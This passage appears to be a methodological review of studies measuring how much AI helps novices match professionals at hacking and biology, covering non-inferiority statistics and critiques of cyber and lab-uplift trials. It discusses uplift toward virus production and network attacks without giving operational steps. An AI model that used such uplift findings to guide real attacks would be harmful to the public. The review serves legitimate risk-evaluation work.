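If a study has 10 professionals and 75 assisted novices, and both groups succeed 60% of the time, the 90% interval for the difference extends 1.645 × √(0.24/10 + 0.24/75) ≈ 0.27, or 27 points, in each direction. To show non-inferiority with a margin of 15 points, the novices would have to finish about 12 points ahead. If the groups are truly equal, a lead that large occurs only about 23% of the time. Replacing the 75 novices with a million would narrow the interval only to ±25 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 10 professionals, each of whom accounts for 10 points of their group's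 success rate.

Even ±27 is only approximate. Marley-Zagar and colleagues advise against trusting such formulas when the expected number of successes or failures in any group is below about 5, and 10 professionals with a 60% success rate would have only 4 expected failures. They recommend checking the power by simulation.

### Several tasks per person

Researchers can get more information from each professional by setting several tasks and measuring the share each person solves. For trials like these, the European Medicines Agency similarly advises against reducing a continuous measure to success or failure.

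Giving each person ten tasks cuts the number of people needed by less than a factor of ten, because someone who solves one task is more likely to solve the next. With t tasks per person and a correlation of ρ between the same person's results on different tasks, a study needs (1 + (t − 1)ρ) ÷ t times as many people as it would with one task each. For ten tasks and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 0.37, so equal groups need 49 people each instead of 132. At that correlation, the factor can't fall below 0.3 however many tasks are added, so each group needs at least 40 people.

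Analysts who ignore this correlation can reach a false conclusion. If each person in the study with 10 professionals and 75 novices attempted ten tasks, there would be 100 attempts by professionals and 750 by novices. If the analysts treated each attempt as a separate person, the interval would shrink from ±27 points to about ±9, and a tie would appear to show non-inferiority with a margin of 15 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the correct interval is about ±16.5 points, which is too wide for a tie to show non-inferiority with that margin.

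The tasks are also a sample, and professionals may be far ahead on one and level with the novices on another. If the true gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, using ten tasks adds about ±10 points of uncertainty to any claim about hacking tasks in general, however many people take part. Combining this with the uncertainty about people widens the interval to roughly ±20 points. Researchers can leave out the uncertainty about tasks only if they limit their claim to the ten tasks they used.

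### Averages, typical people and the best performers

All of these calculations compare averages, but two groups with the same average can have very different scores. Suppose a third of professionals score 50 points, a third score 60 and a third score 70, so their average and median are both 60. One AI system brings every novice to 61 points. Another leaves 70% of novices at 45 but raises the other 30% to 95.

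| | All novices score 61 | 70% score 45, 30% score 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 61 | 60 |
| Chance that a random novice beats a random professional | 67% | 30% |
| Share of novices above the median professional | 100% | 30% |
| Share of novices above every professional | 0% | 30% |

Both groups of novices match the professionals on average. Only the group in which everyone scores 61 meets the standard of beating a typical professional, but if the concern is exceptional attackers, they appear only in the uneven group.

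Novices can also score below the professional average while beating most professionals. If nine professionals score 50 and one scores 150, their average is 60. Novices who all score 55 are 5 points below that average but outscore nine of the ten professionals.

Comparing averages makes sense when harm grows in proportion to the score, such as when each point is another compromised machine. The chance that a random novice beats a random professional is useful when the points are somewhat arbitrary, as on a severity scale for findings, because it depends only on who scored higher. But this measure counts a one-point win the same as a fifty-point win, and with 10 professionals and 75 novices whose scores follow the same distribution, its 90% interval is still about 50% ± 16 percentage points. Tomek and colleagues' free online calculator includes an equivalence test for it.

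The share of novices above the median professional is the easiest measure to explain, but a small group of professionals gives only an uncertain estimate of that median. With ten professionals, there is about an 11% chance that the true median for the profession lies below the third-lowest score or above the third-highest. Researchers who treat the observed median as exact when they count the novices above it will be too confident.

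The best performers are the hardest to compare. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare behaviour rather than average effects, but a small trial can easily miss exceptional people. If 1% of novices could do something exceptional with AI, a sample of 75 would include none of them 47% of the time. Comparing the top scorer in each group also favours the larger group. If 75 novices and 10 professionals were equally skilled, the best of the 85 would be a novice 88% of the time. Comparing the groups at a fixed percentile avoids this bias, but with only 10 professionals, the top 10% is one person.

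### Testing the share of the gap closed

Small groups also make the share of the gap closed unreliable, because its denominator contains P₀, the professionals' success rate. Suppose unassisted novices succeed 30% of the time, assisted novices 45% and professionals 60%, so that AI closes half the gap. With ten professionals, the 90% interval for P₀ runs from about 35% to 85%. The share would be 15/5, or 300%, at the low end and 15/55, or 27%, at the high end. This range leaves out the uncertainty about the novices.

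Tang, Yu and Tang (2014), in *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials*, avoid the division. To show that AI has closed more than a fraction θ of the gap, researchers can test whether

**N₁ − θP₀ − (1 − θ)N₀ > 0**

This is the same claim rearranged, as long as professionals do better than unassisted novices, so the researchers have to establish that first. If θ is one half, they test whether assisted novices score above the midpoint between the other two groups. The expression stays stable when the gap between those two groups is small, and an error in P₀ changes it by only half the size of the error.

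It is also a non-inferiority test whose margin is a fraction of the gap, so it has the weakness that the European Medicines Agency identifies. Researchers still have to explain why losing half of a professional's advantage wouldn't matter.

Tang and colleagues simulated trials with 30 or 60 participants in total. The simplest large-sample method had a median false-positive rate of 6.5% instead of the intended 5%. Two methods designed for small samples, one of which simulates many repeats of the trial, stayed very close to 5%. A study with ten professionals should use one of these two methods.

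### Registering the margin in advance

Researchers should publish the margin and its justification before they collect data. If the interval for P₀ − N₁ is −5 to 17, the study succeeds with a margin of 20 but not with a margin of 15, and both margins look reasonable. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to show convincingly that the results didn't influence the choice. It also considers it rarely acceptable to turn a trial that failed to find a difference into a non-inferiority trial. Similarly, a hacking study that tried and failed to show that professionals were better can't conclude from that alone that the novices matched them.

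The registration should also name one main measure. Researchers who calculate an average, a chance of winning, a share above the median and a top score can usually find one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

The researchers also need a rule for counting dropouts. Suppose ten professionals start, two leave early to deal with a client, and six of the remaining eight succeed. P₀ is 75% if the researchers exclude the two who left and 60% if they count them as failures. That difference equals the entire 15-point margin. The researchers can commit to one method and report the result of the other as a check.

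### What a trial of realistic size can support

A trial with 10 professionals, 75 assisted novices and 75 unassisted novices can measure uplift fairly well. If AI raises novices' success on a single task from 30% to 60%, the 90% interval for the uplift is 30 ± 13 percentage points, and the small number of professionals doesn't affect it.

The same trial can also detect a very large gap. If 70% of professionals and 28% of assisted novices succeed, the interval for the gap runs from about 17 to 67 percentage points. The researchers could conclude that the novices were more than 15 points behind, but not whether the gap was closer to 17 points or 67.

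The trial can't support a claim that the groups are equal. If professionals succeed 60% of the time and assisted novices 58%, the novices could be anywhere from 29 points behind to 25 points ahead. Ten tasks per person would give the trial 80% power to show that novices are within 25 points of professionals on those tasks. But novices who succeed 35% of the time would then count as matching professionals who succeed 60% of the time, and few people would consider those rates equal.

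A convincing trial is still feasible. If each person attempts ten tasks and the correlation is 0.3, 33 professionals and 99 assisted novices are enough for a 15-point margin. If the correlation is 0.6, the trial needs 57 professionals and 171 assisted novices. A pilot can roughly estimate the correlation before anyone funds the full trial.

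## The same comparison in biology and data analysis

Researchers have compared assisted novices, unassisted novices and unassisted experts in data science and biology, though not yet in hacking. On some tasks in both fields, the assisted novices did nearly as well as the experts or outperformed them. A laboratory trial that scored finished work instead of answers found much less benefit from AI.

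### Consultants against data scientists

*GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024) describes an early use of this design by the consulting firm BCG. In the experiment, 480 consultants each attempted two of three data-science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. A random half used ChatGPT with GPT-4. The researchers compared both halves with 44 data scientists who worked without AI.

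The coding task was to clean and merge two sets of sales data in Python and find the top five customers. The table sets the data scientists' score at 100%.

| | With AI | Without AI | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All consultants | 86% | 37% | 78% |
| Consultants who had never written code | 84% | 29% | 77% |

The assisted consultants were also about 10% faster than the data scientists. The 86% figure would count as a match if novices had to score at least three-quarters as high as professionals, but not if they had to score within 10 points of them. Neither test accounts for random variation.

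The result also depended on the task. When participants had to build a model to predict football results, assisted consultants were less likely to perform as well as data scientists. They were 15 percentage points more likely than unassisted consultants to choose and apply suitable machine-learning methods, but the AI also misled some of them, because it tended to get the goal wrong when they pasted in the whole task at once.

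Most of the consultants were used to cleaning data with no-code tools, so they knew what a correct result looked like. With AI, those who rated themselves as moderate coders scored 10 to 20 points higher than self-described novices on all three tasks, and matched the data scientists on two. If hacking is similar, programmers and system administrators will probably match professional testers before people with no technical background do.

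### What people retain without the tool

Sack and colleagues also gave everyone a final assessment with questions about all three tasks. Since each person had done only two, those who hadn't done the coding task served as a control group for those who had. The two groups scored the same, so writing working code with ChatGPT had taught people nothing measurable about data science. But participants had only 90 minutes and hadn't been told there would be a test.

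People can learn more when learning is the aim. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews randomised experiments, including one in which the group that had used ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on a 214-question orthopaedics exam taken without it. That gain would move an average student to about the 66th percentile. In another experiment, 572 students studied Esperanto with web browsing only, unrestricted ChatGPT, or ChatGPT with advice on how to learn from it. A hacking study could use the same three groups and then test everyone without AI.

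Skill retention matters for misuse mainly if the attacker can lose access to the AI. If the provider closes the account of a criminal who has learnt nothing, he falls back to the level of an unassisted novice, whereas a professional would keep his skills. Someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer is less likely to lose access.

### Novices and experts on biology questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks and divided them by background. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had a technical background and could program in Python, did the longer coding tasks, typically one each, either with or without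 AI.

Participants with AI could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Those without AI could use the internet but switched off Google's AI summaries. The time limit ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%.

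Four of the eight task sets had scores from experts who worked without AI, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three of them. The table shows two of those three and the exception.

| Test | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average model) |
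| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best model) |

Without AI, the novices scored 5.1% on the virology test and 10.4% on the pathogen test, so both tests could clearly separate experts from unassisted novices. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, which is also the source of o3's score, the virology experts answered questions in their own sub-areas. But the questions were so hard that even these experts got more than three-quarters of them wrong, and novices who beat the experts were still wrong most of the time.

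### Whether the experts had the same conditions

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. Both groups could look things up, but the experts couldn't consult colleagues. The extra time probably helped the novices with AI, whose scores rose during the session on most of the tests, including the pathogen test. Novices without AI barely improved, which suggests that extra time helps little without the knowledge to use it. The experts had that knowledge, so another hour might have improved their scores a lot.

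Zhang and colleagues collected data that allow a fairer comparison. Participants recorded their best guess every 30 minutes, so the researchers could compare the novices' first guesses with the experts' final answers. If the novices were still ahead, the time limits couldn't explain their lead.

The multiple-choice comparisons with experts rest on the same ten novices, so they are too imprecise to support a formal claim of equality, however many questions each novice answered. Some of the study's participants were also somewhat unusual for novices because they had experience testing language models and writing prompts. One person working without AI mentioned drawing on past laboratory work, which is a reason not to rely on self-reported inexperience.

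The meaning of "expert" varies across these tests. For another of the task sets, SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a comparison group of PhD biologists with at least one year of experience in molecular biology and two in coding, a standard someone can meet early in their career.

### When the person lowers the score

On most of the tests, the best AI model working alone beat the novices using AI. On the molecular biology test, it scored almost twice as high as they did. A novice who pasted each question into the right model and copied its answer would often have beaten both the experts and the novices who tried to contribute.

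The novices may have trusted the AI too little. About 83% of those with AI tried to check its answers, and about half were unsure which of several models to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. Comparing novices with whichever model scored best overstates the AI's advantage, though, because a novice doesn't know in advance which model that will be. On the pathogen test, the assisted novices did as well as the average model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, they scored 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model, so novices with AI sometimes do better than the AI alone.

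Assisted novices could therefore score higher with the same models if they learned when to defer to them. A study that reports N₁ should also report the AI's score on the same tasks when it works alone. If the AI alone beats the professionals but assisted novices don't, the way novices use the AI is limiting their scores, and practice or a better interface could fix that.

### The laboratory trial

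*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a lab for four hours a day over eight weeks. They had equipment and goals, but no instructions beyond safety training. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

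The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, gives the results for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
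|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The trial doesn't show that AI was useless. It had nine successes in total, and the confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of 22 recorded steps, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

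No experts took part in the trial, so it measures how much AI helps novices but not whether assisted novices match experts. It doesn't contradict the finding that assisted novices can beat experts on written questions.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Perhaps people who have done a job for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. This is another reason to distrust the difficulty labels that experts assign to hacking tasks. Pilot tests can mislead too, since the laboratory tasks had looked easier in Hong and colleagues' pilots than they turned out to be.

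### What answers predict about practice

One explanation for the difference between the studies is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing or watching. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for tasks like handling cells without contaminating them.

Bad advice was another obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it often gave incorrect advice. For example, a 2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right. If wrong advice held people back, a repeat of the trial with current models could find a larger uplift even with equally clumsy novices.

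*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that inexperience was never much of a safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since 55% of the novices without AI managed to grow human cells. But few novices completed the other two core tasks, with or without AI.

The outcome measures also differed. A test counts each question separately, while the laboratory trial required success at three tasks, each with several steps. Small disadvantages add up over a sequence. Suppose a job has six steps, and professionals have a 90% chance of completing each one while assisted novices have an 85% chance. If the steps are independent, 53% of the professionals finish the job but only 38% of the novices do. This 15-point gap could exceed the margin even if the 5-point gap on each step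 does not.

Writing a plan falls between answering questions and doing the work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as with the internet alone. The laboratory trial is a reason not to assume an equally large uplift in carrying out the plan. It is still unclear how well test scores predict laboratory ability, and UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) announces a grant to study this.

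### What carries over to hacking

Hacking doesn't require a manual skill like pipetting. If an AI writes a correct command, a novice can paste it in and it works as well as if a professional had typed it. In that respect, hacking is more like the consultants' coding task than laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) points out that the physical barriers in biology would largely disappear if a novice used AI to design an experiment and had trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. In hacking, an AI agent can already carry out the work.

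Hacking also gives faster feedback than biology. A novice in the laboratory might wait days to learn that the cells had died, and one answering a biology question did not find out during the session whether the answer was right. An exploit usually works or fails within seconds, and the novice can paste the error message back into the chat. Wrong advice therefore wastes less time, unless it gets the novice caught.

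The arithmetic of long sequences also applies to hacking, since an attack on a company network can take dozens of steps. A defended network also has people trying to stop the attacker, and none of these three studies tested how people perform against an opponent.

Some of the laboratory trial's methods would transfer easily to a hacking study. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools for the control group, and in the exit survey only 4 of its 76 members admitted to occasional AI use. Leaving those four out changed none of the conclusions. The figure depends on participants answering honestly, but it suggests that researchers can keep most people away from AI for weeks, so a ban for two days of hacking should be feasible.

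Keeping up with new models is harder. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, but most of the costs were fixed, so adding another model would have been straightforward. A hacking trial could likewise add a group of novices with a newer model and compare them with the same professionals, as long as the tasks stayed secret and the conditions didn't change.

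## What hacking trials with human participants found

The laboratory trial in biology randomised access to AI but included no experts, and the largest hacking trial also had none. Two other hacking trials tested both novices and experts with and without AI. In the one Meta ran in 2024, everyone worked first without AI and then with it. The other randomised access to AI and appears to be the closest anyone has come to the full comparison, but it covers only reverse engineering, working out what a compiled program does without its source code.

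### An hour without AI, then an hour with it

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* reports a trial in which 62 Meta employees attacked machines on Hack The Box, a hacking practice site. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Everyone spent an hour on one challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B as a chat assistant. Meta counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from mapping the network to gaining higher privileges.

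With Llama, novices completed 22% more phases and took about 9 minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than 2 minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Meta warns that the study could detect only large effects. A 22% rise can also be small in absolute terms, since a novice who would otherwise complete one phase of four would complete 1.2 on average. No novice finished either challenge, and one experienced participant said the AI was "as bad as I am at solving HTB [Hack The Box] host boxes".

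The same data allow a comparison between AI-assisted novices and unassisted experts, but in its main findings, Meta compares each group only with itself. Comparing across groups is unreliable because participants always worked without AI in the first hour and with it in the second. The assisted novices therefore faced a different challenge from the unassisted experts and had already practised for an hour. If the second challenge was slightly easier, assisted novices would look closer to the experts than they were.

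The experts' results allow a rough correction. If Llama made no difference to experts, and their 6% drop came entirely from tiredness or a harder second challenge, then the true benefit to novices, who faced the same conditions, would be about 30% (1.22 ÷ 0.94). But novices probably learnt more than experts from the first hour, which would make the true benefit smaller. Meta names this learning as a possible confounder. It also mentions sessions that ran into people's meetings, and participants who let the AI finish long answers so that the observers would have the complete output. Giving a random half of the participants AI in the first hour would have removed most of this confounding.

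Meta also plotted completion curves for both groups with and without AI. Comparing assisted novices with unassisted experts on these curves would understate the experts' lead, because each curve shows the share of the phases a group *started* that it completed within a given number of minutes. People who get stuck early never start the later phases, so those phases don't count against them. For example, someone who gets stuck in the third of the four phases has completed two of the three they started, or 67%, while someone who gets stuck in the fourth has completed 75%, a gap of 8 points. Out of all four phases, the same two people have completed 50% and 75%, a gap of 25 points.

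Finishing the whole challenge is a cleaner measure. None of the 31 novices finished it with AI. If as few as six of the 31 experts had finished it without AI, the difference would be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). Meta's main findings don't include the number of experts who did.

Mistakes in sorting people into experts and novices would also shrink the measured gap between the two groups, so assisted novices would need a smaller improvement to match the experts. If true experts complete 80% of the phases and novices 30%, but a fifth of the people counted as experts perform like novices, the expert average falls to 70% and the gap from 50 points to 40.

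Llama 3 405B is also far behind the models people can use today. The study is now mostly useful as a lesson in design.

### A large randomised trial without professionals

RAND, an American research institute, ran a larger trial between September 2025 and January 2026, which AISI commissioned. Aguirre and colleagues gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models from OpenAI (o3 and GPT-5), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of questions that together make up a complete attack. The researchers divided them into novices and "technical participants". Neither group consisted of professional penetration testers, although some of the technical participants had a cybersecurity background, according to Sperisen and colleagues.

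| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in completing the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
| Speed with AI, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Aguirre and colleagues say the evidence that novices benefit more is limited, and a rough calculation shows why. If the two tiers were equally large, each would have had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. With success rates around 40%, the 95% interval for the novices' uplift would run from about −4 to 40 points. The 13-point difference between the two uplifts would have a wider interval, from about −18 to 44. A ceiling effect could also explain part of the difference, if most of the technical participants could complete the easiest chain without help.

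The speed ratios exclude participants who didn't finish. If some slow participants finished only because they had AI, the ratio of 2.2 understates how much AI speeds up a given novice. Neither ratio was statistically significant.

The novices' uplift was strongest on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Professionals don't need this help, so an AI that mainly gets novices started brings them roughly to the point where a professional begins. A large uplift on the early questions is therefore weak evidence that novices are catching up with professionals on the rest of the attack.

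Refusals hindered some participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused at least once, and 40% of the people refused needed three or more follow-ups. The uplift figures therefore apply to the models with their safeguards in place.

Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. This result is hard to interpret because there was no professional group. If most professionals would have succeeded in the eight hours available, the harder chains separate the groups well, and novices with 2025 chatbots were far below professional level. If professionals would have failed too, the chains were too long or too hard for the time limit, and the result shows nothing about the gap. AI agents solved all the challenges in a later RAND run, which proves that they were solvable but not that a person could have solved them in eight hours.

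Testing even ten professionals could have settled this. If eight of them had completed a chain that none of 39 assisted novices completed, the 95% intervals would have put the professionals' true success rate at 44% or more and the novices' at 9% or less, a gap of at least 35 points.

The easiest chain leaves a similar question open, because nobody measured how many professionals would have completed it.

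### All four groups in reverse engineering

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 novices and 24 experts. Each person analysed two programs, one with AI and one without. The researchers chose at random which program came with AI and which came first, so they avoided the problem with the order in Meta's trial. Their reverse engineering study is an exception to the usual statement that no hacking trial has combined random assignment of AI with an expert group.

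One of the programs was an encrypted file manager, and the other used its own network protocol. Participants read the code in IDA Pro, a standard tool, and explained in writing how an attacker could obtain the flag. For the program they analysed with AI, they had an IDA Pro add-on that could summarise functions, recognise known algorithms, suggest clearer names, look for vulnerabilities and explain library functions. The researchers observed about 109 hours of work in total.

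The trial measured how much participants understood and how quickly. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that uses the same programs, explains that each program had seven points to understand and that a participant's understanding rate is the score divided by the time taken. AI raised the novices' rate by about 98%, to the level of the experts, while the experts gained little. Taken at face value, these results mean that experts without AI worked at about twice the rate of novices without AI and at about the same rate as novices with it. The experts' lead over unassisted novices also shows that the tasks could detect a difference in skill (assay sensitivity), at least on this measure.

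This is the best evidence so far that AI-assisted novices can match unassisted experts at a hacking skill. But two people can earn points at the same rate while understanding different amounts of the program. An expert who earns six points in 90 minutes and a novice who earns three points in 45 minutes both earn four points an hour. The expert understands nearly the whole program, while the novice has missed more than half of it and may not be able to attack it. Participants decided when they had understood enough, so someone who stopped after the easy parts could have a high rate. The share of assisted novices who found a working route to the flag, and the time they took, would be more informative for a claim about misuse.

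The comparison is also imprecise. Basque and colleagues describe statistical tests for differences between groups, not a non-inferiority test with a margin. With 24 assisted novices and 24 unassisted experts, the 90% interval for the difference between their averages extends nearly half a standard deviation on either side of the observed difference. Even if the observed averages were identical, the average novice could still be at only about the 32nd percentile of the experts. Basque and colleagues also describe the result slightly inconsistently, writing in the abstract that the novices' rate matches that of experts, but in the introduction that AI helps novices "approach expert levels".

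It is also unclear how inexperienced the novices were. The researchers recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts and wanted people who had already used language models for reverse engineering. Their recruits included students who had taken courses such as malware analysis, who are closer to junior analysts than to people with no hacking skill. The result may therefore show that AI can replace several years of experience, without showing that it can replace the initial training.

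Some of the experts came from six well-known security companies, but the division into experts and novices relied on self-report. Participants got a $50 gift card for an average of about 137 minutes of work. That is roughly $22 an hour, which is low for a professional and may have affected how hard the experts tried. Participants also couldn't run the programs, use a debugger, or use any advanced tools other than the AI. These restrictions applied to both groups but probably hindered the experts more, because experts are more likely to know how to use a debugger. Low pay and missing tools would each lower P₀, making it easier for novices to catch up.

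The AI was most useful for recognising standard algorithms, which participants did up to 2.4 times as fast with it. It sometimes made experts perform worse, particularly when it reported vulnerabilities that weren't there. Finding vulnerabilities is much more central to penetration testing than recognising a well-known encryption routine, so a trial that gave more weight to finding them might have shown a smaller benefit.

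In all three trials, AI appeared to help less skilled people more. If skill made no difference to the benefit, three independent trials would all show larger gains for novices one time in eight, so the agreement is suggestive but not conclusive. Basque and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence of the three because an understanding rate has no fixed maximum, unlike the share of people who complete an easy chain. The experts' small gain is therefore less likely to be due to a lack of room to improve on the measure.

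### Competitions in which teams choose whether to use AI

Hacking competitions have far more participants than any of these trials, but the teams decide whether to use AI. In November 2025, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of the 36 challenges in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event organised by Hack The Box. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* calls this the "largest controlled comparison" of its kind. All teams had the same challenges and deadline, but they were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the AI teams may have done better partly because their members were more skilled.

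Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams. It calculated this ratio separately for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which favors whichever group is in the numerator. For example, if AI teams solve one challenge twice as often as human teams and another half as often, the average ratio is (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25, so the AI teams appear to be 25% better. Dividing the human rate by the AI rate instead would make the human teams appear 25% better. In the real data, the average solve rate on the very easy challenges was 42.6% for AI teams and 19.1% for human teams, a ratio of 2.2, but the average of the per-challenge ratios was 2.4.

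Much of the AI teams' advantage also comes from the larger share of human teams that solved nothing. Of the AI teams, 87 of 120 (72.5%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of 958 human teams (46%). Among teams that solved something, the average solve rates were 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7. Together, these figures imply average solve rates of about 20% for all active AI teams and 7% for all active human teams, a ratio of roughly 2.7. Part of the advantage may reflect commitment, because a human-only team can sign up on a whim, try one challenge and leave, whereas a team that connects an AI agent to the competition has already put in some work.

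Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69. Hack The Box ranked the teams by their contest results and didn't measure experience, but it treats this drop as evidence about careers. It labels all active teams "early career", the top quarter "mid career" and the top 5% "elite", so the "early career" tier includes the elite teams. Some of the narrowing is inevitable because no team can solve more than 100% of the challenges. If the best human teams solve 60%, an AI team's solve rate can be at most 1.67 times theirs.

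The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. This is weaker evidence for unassisted skill than it seems, because there were eight times as many human-only teams as AI teams. If the two kinds of team were equally good, a human-only team would come first about 89% of the time.

A later competition suggests that stronger teams are more likely to use AI. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* covers a 2026 contest for companies' security teams. Of the 54 teams that registered accounts for AI agents, 17 were in the top 25 and only 16 were in the next 75. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* points out that the teams that brought agents were the ones that least needed help. Hack The Box accepts that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags,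 so they probably can't explain most of the leaders' success, unless people also submitted flags that an AI had found. If skilled teams were also keener on AI in NeuroGrid, the figure of 3.2 overstates what AI contributed.

Undeclared AI use by "human-only" teams would have the opposite effect. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes hacking competitions in which participants are adopting AI rapidly and some misuse it. NeuroGrid's results don't show whether this bias is larger or smaller than the one from self-selection.

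Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the conclusions. It sells cybersecurity training and advises companies to train their staff in both security and directing AI agents. Its business benefits from the conclusion that AI's advantage shrinks at the top and still depends on skilled supervision. The underlying counts are still useful, and more reliable than the career advice.

Competition results can also serve as a benchmark for a single novice. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, a student solved four of five challenges with an AI agent framework. The student had about six years' experience of operating and engineering computer systems, and had practised with the tool on challenges from another competition. The comparison group was 29 people who had attempted the national challenges and later reported their own skill and solving times. It was not a professional group,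 since only about four called themselves experts, and it was not clearly unassisted, since 69% had some experience of using AI in their work. The numbers for each challenge were smaller. Four people reported trying the one challenge the student failed, and only one of them had solved it.

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of using AI in a student competition with 16 challenges. The 17 teams that directed a language model themselves solved an average of 2.7 challenges, the two that left the work to agents averaged 5.5, and the three that combined both approaches averaged 7.7. Teams chose their own approach, and building an agent takes more engineering skill than chatting with a model, so the ranking may partly reflect the teams' engineering skill. Every team used AI, so the study has no unassisted group for comparison.

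### Which groups each study tested

Only two trials, Meta's and Basque and colleagues', tested all four groups, and only the second of these randomised the use of AI. The table leaves out Lin and colleagues' study, which compared ten professionals against AI agents, because it had no novices. "Unsorted" means that people of this kind probably took part, but the researchers didn't separate them from others.

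| Study | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Professionals without AI | Professionals with AI | Who used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CYBERSECEVAL 3* | 31 | The same 31 | 31 experts | The same 31 | Everyone, in the second hour |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | A random half |
| Basque and colleagues | 24, some with training | The same 24 | 24 self-reported experts | The same 24 | Everyone, on one program chosen at random |
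| Hack The Box, 2025 and 2026 competitions | Unsorted | Unsorted | Unsorted | Unsorted | Teams that chose to |
| *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* | No | One | Unsorted | Unsorted | The student, and possibly some of the comparison group |
| Xi and colleagues | No | Student teams | No | Five people in a separate expert track | Everyone |

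## What tests of AI agents against professionals add

Most of the novices in these trials used a chat assistant, so their scores depended heavily on their ability to act on its advice. Other researchers have compared professionals with agents that work alone. These tests include no novices, but they provide some evidence of what a novice could do with an agent.

### From the agent to the novice

If an agent performs as well as professionals and a novice can start it, the assisted novice may match the professionals too. For this to follow, the novice has to be able to:

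- get access to the agent and pay for it
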